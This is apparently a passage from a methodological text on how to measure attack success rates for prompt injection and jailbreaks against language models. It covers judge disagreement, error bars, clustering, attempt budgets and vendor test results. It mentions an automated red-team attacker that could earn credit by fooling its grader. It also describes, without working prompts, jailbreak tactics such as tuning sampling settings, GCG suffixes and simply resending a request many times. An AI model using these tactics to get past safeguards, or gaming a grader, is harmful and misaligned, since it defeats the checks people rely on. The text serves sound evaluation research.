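The judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of replies for 22 of the 25 attack types, and on more than half for six of them. They disagreed on 97 percent of replies for the attack type named "misleading" in Garak, but on only 1.3 percent for "continuation".

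Two judges can disagree about individual replies and still produce the same success rate, for example if each counts ten replies that the other rejects. In this study the totals often differed, and Erez and colleagues report that scores could vary by up to 33 percent in either direction depending on the judge. Some of the disagreement may come from the criteria, since general instructions can define success differently from a rule written for one type of attack. In that case the judges would be measuring different quantities, and it would be misleading to call either one inaccurate.

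To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, to check each reply in several steps without access to the earlier labels. Measured against its verdicts, their approach raised accuracy from 72 to 89 percent. GPT-5.2 might make some of the same mistakes as Grok, though they also compared it with human labels and found it reliable. An accuracy of 89 percent is still too low for testing a strong system. If a system resisted every attack and the judge was right about 89 percent of its replies, the measured attack success rate would be 11 percent.

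Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In one jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look more secure. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet. A customer looking for the more secure of the two would have chosen differently depending on the judge, a detail that few readers check.

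### Checking what an agent did

Tests of agents can avoid much of this because an attack on an agent is usually meant to cause an action, and actions leave traces. In OpenAI's test of its Atlas browser, the planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter. A program can check the simulated outbox to find out whether the letter was sent, and to whom, so a tester doesn't have to interpret the agent's reply. It can also check whether a file has reached an outside address, money has left an account or a password has changed.

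This is more reliable than reading the agent's final message, which may show nothing unusual. An agent could send a confidential file to a stranger, finish its owner's task, and report only the task. A judge that saw only the final message would record the attack as failed.

Jailbreaks rarely allow this kind of check. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the test environment contains only text, and an expert has to judge whether that text would help anyone.

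Outcome checks still depend on a definition of success. Suppose the agent writes the resignation letter and then asks its owner whether to send it. The attacker has changed the agent's behaviour, but no harm follows unless the owner agrees. A program that searches the outbox would count this as a failed attack, while a stricter tester might count it as a successful one. The definition can also be too narrow, as when a check for a particular attachment misses an agent that pastes the file's contents into the body of the email. Some goals leave no clear trace. If a shopping assistant recommends a worse product after reading a planted instruction, somebody has to decide whether the instruction caused the recommendation or the assistant would have made it anyway.

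Attackers can also learn to exploit the grader that decides whether an attack succeeded. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learns by trial and error which attacks succeed. If it gets credit whenever the grader records a success, it can earn that credit by fooling the grader instead of the target model. OpenAI says it improved the grading in its newer tests to remove ambiguity and make it harder to exploit.

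### Direct and indirect injection

A threat model includes the route an attack takes to reach the model. OpenAI reports separate results for direct injection, through the chat, and indirect injection, through the output of tools. GPT-Red writes the attacks, and in each test the attacker controls a single message. OpenAI divides successful attacks by the number of times it queried the model, so the result is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of goals the attacker achieved.

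The GPT-5.6 results, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports, are failure rates. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's as the share of attacks the model resisted. The results for GPT-6 Sol come from an October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and appear in the same form in Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Expressed as attack success rates, they are:

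| Model | Date of results | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each fail against 0.01 percent of direct attacks, but Sol fails against indirect attacks almost 14 times as often as Astra. A company choosing an email agent by the direct figure would see no difference between them, although indirect injection is the main danger for an agent that reads strangers' email. Larger models aren't always better at resisting indirect attacks. TechRepublic gives indirect failure rates of 3.32 and 2.94 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, both lower than Sol's.

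The direct and indirect tests use different tasks and goals as well as different routes, so the gap between the columns does not isolate the effect of the route. Indirect attacks may still be harder to resist. Comparing models within a column is safer, as long as OpenAI kept the test the same.

If the judge for the direct tests had wrongly counted even one in a thousand failed attacks as a success, false positives alone would have produced a rate of about 0.1 percent. A reported rate of 0.01 percent therefore shows that false positives were very rare. But it doesn't show how many successful attacks the judge missed. A judge that caught only half of the successful attacks would have halved the reported rate.

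OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and says this made the model highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. It continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. The table therefore shows how well these models resist the kind of attacker that helped to train them, and an attacker using other methods might succeed more often.

Other tests of the same models gave very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in a set of known attacks planted in the output of connectors, which link a model to outside services. It resisted 91 percent of a stronger set aimed at search and function calls. Both sets consist of indirect injections, so by August OpenAI had published indirect failure rates of 0, 9 and 3.77 percent for this model. OpenAI dropped the first two tests from the Astra card, saying that recent models had saturated them, which means the scores were too close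 to perfect to tell models apart.

The Astra card also includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, using 1,810 attacks selected from public contests held in 2026. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Astra in a given scenario, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own indirect test, 0.21 percent of attempts against Astra succeeded. The extra attempts can't explain the whole difference, because 15 attempts at that rate give at most a 3.15 percent chance of any success. Gray Swan's attacks or scenarios must have been harder for Astra than OpenAI's. Both tests show that Astra is more resistant than its predecessor, and I put more weight on that agreement than on either percentage.

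A good result for injection also doesn't imply a good result for jailbreaks, or for the next version of the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company found the models' resistance to jailbreaks had regressed, and then adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests.

### How bad a success is

Success criteria that record only whether an attack succeeded leave out how much harm it did. Suppose two systems each face 100 attacks. Ten attacks make the first system send a harmless email, and two make the second leak a confidential file. The attack success rate is 10 percent for the first system and 2 percent for the second, but most owners would prefer the first.

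One remedy is to give each kind of outcome a weight. If a leaked file counts ten times as much as a harmless email, the first system scores 10 and the second 20, so the second looks worse. If a leaked file counts three times as much, the second scores 6 and looks better. The ranking depends on the weights, which cannot be measured and which a hospital and a shoe shop might reasonably set differently.

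Publishing a separate rate for each kind of outcome avoids this choice and lets readers apply their own weights. OpenAI does so in a related test, which places agents in simulated workplaces with messaging, email and sales software. The difficulty there comes from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the test measures carelessness more than resistance to attackers, but its results show what a total can hide. With instructions telling the agents when to ask for approval, OpenAI found the following rates of harmful outcomes:

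| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) | 4.6% | 4.5% |

Astra's overall rate is about half of Terra's, but much of that advantage comes from sending fewer messages it shouldn't. The two are practically tied on data exfiltration and close on unauthorised transactions. An owner who mainly fears a data leak would therefore be wrong to conclude from the overall rate that Astra is much safer.

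The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on how many kinds of request it works on. A universal jailbreak does more damage than a trick that works on one request, though each may appear as one success in a list of attacks. Severity also depends on what the attacker still has to do. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers it uses in its products, so a reply that counts as a success in the test might never reach a user. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. If that is right, a jailbreak that defeats only the model is less serious than one that also gets past the classifiers, and a severity rating would have to record which safeguards were on when the jailbreak worked.

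## Turning varying outputs into a stable rate

Even with the goals, success criteria and judge fixed, a tester who makes the same 100 attempts on Monday and again on Tuesday might count 14 successful attacks the first day and 19 the second. Making more attempts steadies the rate by averaging out whatever varies from one attempt to the next, but it can't remove the effect of anything that stays the same throughout the test.

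### What repeated runs average out

The random choice of tokens at temperatures above 0 is the easiest source of variation to handle. Each run makes fresh draws, so lucky refusals and unlucky answers tend to balance out over repeated runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply got the same label as a larger sample 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3 percent of the time at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. That is enough to find out how the model usually responds, but many more runs are needed to find the occasional responses that may be all an attacker needs.

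*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut to stable results. Suppose one token determines whether a model complies or refuses. An attack with a 30 percent chance of success would always fail at temperature 0, and one with a 60 percent chance would always succeed. These errors may not cancel out. In Miller's example, a model's chances of getting each question right are spread evenly between one third and 1, and its average score is 67 percent at temperature 1 but 75 percent at temperature 0. A tester who wants to know how a product behaves should use the product's own temperature and repeat the test more times.

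Numerical differences can change a model's output even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". If a refusal depended on a similar near-tie with the same 992-to-8 split, a tester who ran the attack 20 times would have about an 85 percent chance of never seeing the rarer reply.

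When the company replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions whose results don't depend on how many requests the server handles at once, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the better of two new versions. Repeatable replies help a developer reproduce a fault, but they don't make the measured rate more accurate, because running one attack 1,000 times would give the same result every time, while users on an ordinary server might get different ones.

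Repeated runs average out the effect of server load only if the load during the test resembles the load in normal use. The hardware and the software version can also change the arithmetic, but they usually stay the same throughout a test, so repeated runs don't average out their effects.

The software around the model can matter far more than any of this. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes its figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Repeating the attacks with the safeguards off would make the first figure more precise, but it would still be the wrong rate for anyone using the product with them on.

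The same applies to the system prompt. If a test uses only one, the result partly depends on that prompt's particular effects. A tester can instead sample several system prompts that customers might write. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) similarly treats each prompt template as one item in a sample to estimate how much performance depends on the template.

Updates to the model are harder to handle, because the tester may not know about them. NVISO notes that when a system receives continual updates, its behaviour can change over time even for the same input. Suppose attacks succeed 10 percent of the time until the provider changes the model halfway through a test, and 2 percent of the time afterwards. The measured rate will be about 6 percent, which is wrong for both versions, and running the test for longer only changes how much each version contributes to the average. A tester can record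 the version and date of every run, and repeat some of the first attacks at the end. A good chance of noticing a drop from 10 to 2 percent would require about 135 independent attempts at the start and another 135 at the end.

### Error bars

For the variation that does average out, statisticians have a standard measure of how much remains. If a share p of n independent attempts succeeds, the standard error of the rate is

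SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the rate to 1.96 above it. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15 percent and the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 10 to 20 percent. The "95 percent" describes the method: if testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. Because n is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many attempts.

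Most published comparisons of language models had no error bars in November 2024, when Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed making them standard practice. Developers put the highest score in bold, often without checking whether chance could explain the lead. Miller asked them to report the number of questions and the standard error under each score, and to calculate beforehand how many questions they would need. The proposal was about tests of skill, but the same formulas apply to attack success rates.

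Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many tests are too small for this approximation. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, setting the true score themselves so they could check each interval against it. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. They accept the method for tests with thousands of questions.

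The approximation is worst when the rate is close to zero, which is where developers hope attack success rates will be. If 2 of 100 attacks succeed, the formula gives an interval from −0.7 to 4.7 percent, although no rate can be negative. If none succeed, the standard error is zero, and the interval implies that the true rate is certainly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. For 2 successes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.0 percent. Both methods take only a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use the approximation on a small security test.

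### Why ten runs of one scenario are not ten tests

All these intervals assume that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. In the earlier example, a tester tries ten goals 20 times each and succeeds in 30 of the 200 attempts. If each goal accounts for three successes, the goals appear about equally hard, and the interval of 10 to 20 percent is reasonable. But if all 30 successes fall on two of the goals, the tester has found two weak points, and another sample of ten goals might easily contain none, or four. The standard error calculated from the ten goals' separate success rates is then about 10 percentage points instead of 2.5, so the 200 attempts carry roughly as much information as 13 independent ones.

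Miller separates the two sources of variation. With n goals and K runs of each, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between goals + variance within goals / K) / n

Running each goal more times shrinks only the second term, while adding goals shrinks both. If the goals' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, running each goal twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. With the same spread and 400 runs in total, 100 goals run four times each give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while 400 goals run once each give 2.5. Testers still repeat goals because writing a good new one takes much more work than running an existing one again.

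Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats related results as a group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a related approach for its safety tests, a statistical model in which each prompt has its own effect on all the replies to it.

Different scenarios can also be too similar to count as separate tests. A hundred malicious emails that a program made by rewording ten originals are closer to ten tests than to a hundred. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics questions made from templates. The standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.7 points when each of 100 questions came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. Confidence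 intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

Qiu relies on an old formula from survey research, the design effect:

variance multiplier = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results from each source, and ρ measures how similar those results are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but typically only 0.034 for coding tasks from the same software project, so grouping mattered much less for the coding tasks. For security tests, ρ has to be measured, and it probably differs between kinds of attack.

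A test with few sources also gives little information about how much sources differ. Qiu therefore estimated ρ from 15 other questions and widened the intervals to match. The widened intervals contained the true score between 93 and 98 percent of the time. A security team could do the same with results from its earlier tests. The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 tries succeeded. With ten templates, those intervals contained the true value only 76 percent of the time. This matters for security testers, who often count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds.

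### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a tester runs 72 scenarios ten times each (the numbers come from a published test) and no attack succeeds. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each run has an independent chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

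The bound is about 0.4 percent if all 720 runs are independent, but about 4 percent if only the 72 scenarios are.

The two bounds apply to different success rates. In NIST's February 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish a system's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. For the average success rate on these 72 scenarios, 0.4 percent is the right bound, because the only uncertainty is how the same scenarios would turn out if run again. The safe bound for the success rate across all scenarios of this kind is 4 percent. It allows for the worst case, in which each scenario either always works for the attacker or never does, so nine of its ten runs add no information.

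The correct bound for the wider population probably lies between these figures. With ρ at 0.5, for example, the 720 runs would be worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2.3 percent. But testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because all the results are the same. Unless they have evidence about ρ from elsewhere, reporting the 4 percent bound is prudent.

Attacks may still succeed some of the time even when none succeed in testing. VentureBeat reports that, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of 129 browser environments. That is a good result, but it is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3 percent of similar environments. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of defences against indirect injection, reports that no successes in 40 runs leaves room for a rate of up to 8.8 percent. This is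 the upper end of a Wilson interval and is slightly more cautious than the 7.2 percent given by the formula above.

NIST's guidance also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates how hard each question is and separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. This method often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the guidance, describes results from 22 models on two sets of reasoning questions. The average score was about 83 percent on both. On the first set, models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, so a tester would gain most from adding questions. On the second set, the questions differed less but the answers to any one question varied more, so a tester would gain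 most from adding runs.

Official guidance on testing in general is still at an early stage. NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on the draft practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### The cost of precision

By the rule of 3/n, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a single success to put a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. If one attack succeeds along the way, the requirement rises to about 47,000 runs. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000, for direct injection against its GPT-6 models, and confidence in that figure depends heavily on the number of attempts behind it.

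Getting independent attempts may be a bigger obstacle than money. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people sent an agent about 6,000 emails to try to make it leak a secret. The test used about $500 worth of tokens, and at that price 30,000 attempts would cost $2,500. But if those attempts were spread over only 100 scenarios, they would not all be independent, and the bound for the wider population could still be as high as 3 percent.

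Comparing two systems also takes more tests than people tend to expect. Suppose attacks really succeed 5.5 percent of the time against one system and 2.0 percent against the other. A tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, known as 80 percent power, and accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference between two systems that are equally secure. The number of independent tests needed for each system is approximately

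n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 460. With only 72 tests per system, the expected number of successes would be about four against one system and between one and two against the other, and chance could easily reverse them. Better security makes the comparison harder still: telling 0.55 percent from 0.20 percent takes about 4,800 tests per system, although the ratio between the rates is the same.

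Two methods can reduce these numbers. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, so that the difficulty of the questions partly cancels out. If the systems' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 250 tests would be needed instead of 460. Statistical models can also reduce the number of repeated runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* produced estimates from five trials per task that were close to those from 80. However, this provides no information about kinds of task that the test left out.

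### Attacks outside the sample

A confidence interval is valid only for the population of attacks from which the tested ones are assumed to be a random sample. It also doesn't account for error from the judge's mistakes, which more runs don't reduce.

None of the 6,000 emails sent to the agent in Willison's account obtained the secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against revealing credentials or following commands in emails. If the attempts had been independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05 percent. Many were probably similar, so the real bound should be higher, and it would apply only to emails like the ones people chose to send. It would not cover an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or uses a program to try thousands of variations and keep the best.

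Real attackers don't choose attacks at random from a tester's list either. If CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had run their old hijacking attacks another 100,000 times instead of writing new ones, they would have got a much narrower interval around the old success rate. The new attacks' success rate, which was several times higher, would have been far outside that interval.

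## How the number of attempts changes the result

An attacker who fails once can often try again. A user can resend a refused request until the model answers it, and a stranger who can send an agent one malicious email can usually send fifty. Testers therefore set an attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets for each goal. The budget can change the reported attack success rate from 1 percent to 98 percent for the same system.

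Suppose every attempt on a goal has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is then (1 − p)^k, as before, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, and p is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent for 10 attempts, 63 percent for 100 and 98 percent for 392. An attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of success needs about 3/p attempts, or 300 here. If the developer cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may or may not be much of an obstacle.

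### Best of 392 against one reply

The number 392 comes from the mismatched comparison of two jailbreaks mentioned earlier. Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 13B chat and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the software samples tokens. Huang and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings, collected eight replies under each, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful of the 392 replies. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when it is added to the request. The researchers ran that search for 500 steps and then collected a single reply, using only the final string.

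Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first score is the share of requests on which at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the second is the share on which one particular reply succeeds. The scores measure different quantities, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 doesn't show which method is better. They suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using 392 of its intermediate strings.

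They then tested the effect of the settings themselves. They gave the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 chat 100 harmful requests and collected 49 replies to each request under each of the 49 combinations of settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20 percent under nearly all combinations, changing only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one. A request with a 2 percent chance per reply has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 49 replies. Most of the apparent effect of the settings came from counting a request as a success if any of its many replies succeeded.

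An attacker who can retry many times may not need a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests published by Chu and colleagues, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 tries per request. On the same model, the best jailbreak succeeded for 88 percent of the requests, and most of the others for less than 60 percent.

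The two studies did not use identical judges, so the difference between 83 and 88 percent means little. Both figures also overstate the danger, because many of those 160 requests were harmless and a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 tries. But the comparison undermines the claim that a sophisticated jailbreak works because of its sophistication. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who reports a best-of-many score for a new jailbreak to show that the jailbreak beats simply resending the request. They also suggest a harder comparison, the Best-of-N jailbreak, which makes a small random change to the request before each try.

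A best-of-many score assumes that the attacker can recognise the reply that worked. That is easy with a limerick, but someone who collects 392 sets of technical instructions, most of them wrong, may not know which to follow. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, letting a scoring model choose the reply lowered the success rate only modestly, but Huang and colleagues had trained the scoring model in the same way as the judge, so the two would tend to agree. Attacks on agents don't have this difficulty, since the attacker only needs the agent to act once.

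### Why equal averages come apart

Attacks on two systems can have the same success rate on a single attempt and very different rates after many. Suppose every attack goal has a 5 percent chance of success per attempt against system A. Against system B, one goal in ten has a 50 percent chance per attempt and the others have none. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5 percent in both cases.

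| Share of goals achieved within | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |
| System B | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

System B has only one weak point, which an attacker will find quickly. System A has no obvious weak point, but an attacker who keeps trying will achieve nearly every goal. Even a system that let attackers achieve two goals in ten on the first try, and never the other eight, would do better than A against an attacker with ten tries, although the attacker's success rate on a single attempt would be four times as high.

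For a given average success rate, the formula produces its highest result when every goal is equally hard, so applying it to an average gives an upper limit for independent tries. The further the observed result falls below that limit, the more unevenly the successes are spread across goals. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If every goal had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 percent. The model's weaknesses look fairly widespread at ten attempts, but the result at 100 shows that a good share of the goals were much harder than the average suggested.

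### Claude Opus 4.6 at one attempt and at 200

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with separate results for different kinds of work and numbers of attempts. The attacker in two of the tests was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its indirect injections during the attack. In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking. The results below are for extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts.

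| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Coding, with or without safeguards | 0% | 0% |

The 200-attempt figures are the shares of goals on which at least one attempt succeeded. If each attempt had a 17.8 percent chance of success in every computer-use scenario, ten independent attempts would have produced at least one success in 86 percent of scenarios, and 200 would have done so in practically all of them. But all 200 attempts failed in more than a fifth of the scenarios, even though Shade can learn from its failures, which should have improved the later attempts. Some scenarios must therefore be far harder than others, or Shade kept trying approaches that didn't work there.

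The computer-use percentages at 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which fits the 14 scenarios in Anthropic's later versions of the test. If this version also had 14, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in 8 with them. A different outcome in one scenario would change the result by about seven percentage points.

The safeguards nearly halved the rate for a single attempt but took only about a quarter off the rate for 200. This fits the formula. If a safeguard cuts the chance per attempt from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance over 200 attempts falls only from 98 to 87 percent. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern. In the computer-use test without safeguards, the rate for a single attempt fell from 28.0 to 17.8 percent, but the rate for 200 attempts stayed at 78.6 percent. This is progress for someone worried about a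 single malicious web page, but not for someone facing an attacker who makes 200 attempts.

Anthropic says that success rates in real use would probably be lower, because the scenarios were simple, the agent could always find the planted instructions, and the attacker had optimised its methods against Claude. The choice of attacker mattered. In an older version of the computer-use test, run without extended thinking, the success rate against Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts was 7.14 percent, compared with 85.7 percent in the new version.

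VentureBeat noted that neither OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 nor Google's for Gemini 3 showed how success rates changed with repeated attempts. It also reported that the testing company Promptfoo had found that jailbreak success rates against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent in multi-turn conversations. A tester could count each of those conversations as one attempt, even though the attacker gets another chance with every message. A limit on attempts is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester defines an attempt.

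### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

A success rate per attempt can hide how many attempts the attacker had. When Anthropic introduced its browser defences for Claude Opus 4.5, it reported that 1.4 percent of the attacks the model encountered succeeded, with the attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment. Each result covered between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts, so 1.4 percent represents roughly 31 to 45 successes. These could all have come from one environment. If they were spread evenly across environments and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have succeeded in about three quarters of the environments.

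Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives both counts. Here are its results with extended thinking and without added safeguards, next to the share of scenarios that the formula would predict if all of them were equally hard:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Prediction if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
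| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

The coding and computer-use tests are a real example of systems A and B. Their success rates per attempt are almost identical, but attackers succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the computer-use scenarios. About one attempt in 13 worked in that computer-use scenario, for a total of roughly 15 successes. The developers can study that single scenario closely. The roughly 45 successful coding attempts are spread over 13 scenarios and may have several causes.

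The two counts can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic tested the models again with probes, which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the probes lowered the share of successful attempts from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 7 to 8. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably did not help the attacker. When successes are rare, a scenario can easily have one success in one run of the test and none in the next. But a company that published only one count could choose the one that made its safeguard look effective.

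No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments when it was protected by auto mode, a safeguard that combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this as a possible end to the problem. The result is excellent, but it comes from only ten attempts per environment. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as high as 0.23 percent per attempt in every environment. At that rate, an attacker with 200 independent attempts per environment would succeed at least once in 37 percent of the environments. The result doesn't suggest that the true figure is near that high, but ten attempts per environment are too few to rule it out.

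The right number of attempts to test depends on the threat model. Anthropic describes its own threat model as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

Testers don't have to settle on one budget in advance. If they make n tries on a goal and c of them succeed, they can estimate the chance of at least one success for any smaller number of tries k as

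1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. With 2 successes in 200 tries, for example, the estimate for 15 tries is 14.5 percent. A developer who published c and n for each scenario would let readers work out the rate for the attacker they expect to face. The method can't reach beyond n, and it treats the tries as interchangeable, so it doesn't suit an attacker like Shade that improves with practice.

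### The Gray Swan results within 15 tries

The Opus 4.6 card also included a Gray Swan benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, which covered 19 scenarios and gave attack success rates within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The rate for Opus 4.6 at 100 attempts was 14.8 percent without extended thinking and, unusually, higher with it, at 21.7 percent. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models did too well for the results to distinguish them. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, has 28 scenarios and stops at 15 attempts. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. The testers selected 1,130 attacks from a public contest, all of which had worked on more than one model.

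| Model | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. This difference should, if anything, have helped its competitors.

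The three GPT-5.6 models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own indirect test, where Luna had the lowest failure rate and Sol the highest. OpenAI counted single attempts by its own automated attacker, while the IPI benchmark counts success within 15 attempts using human-written attacks. Either difference could explain the reversal.

Two results may not be comparable even if they allow the same number of attempts, because the attacks may differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 27 percent in the Gray Swan test that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, rather than 20.0 percent, because that test used a different set of attacks. For the same reason, Astra's 8.5 percent in that test isn't directly comparable with the 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

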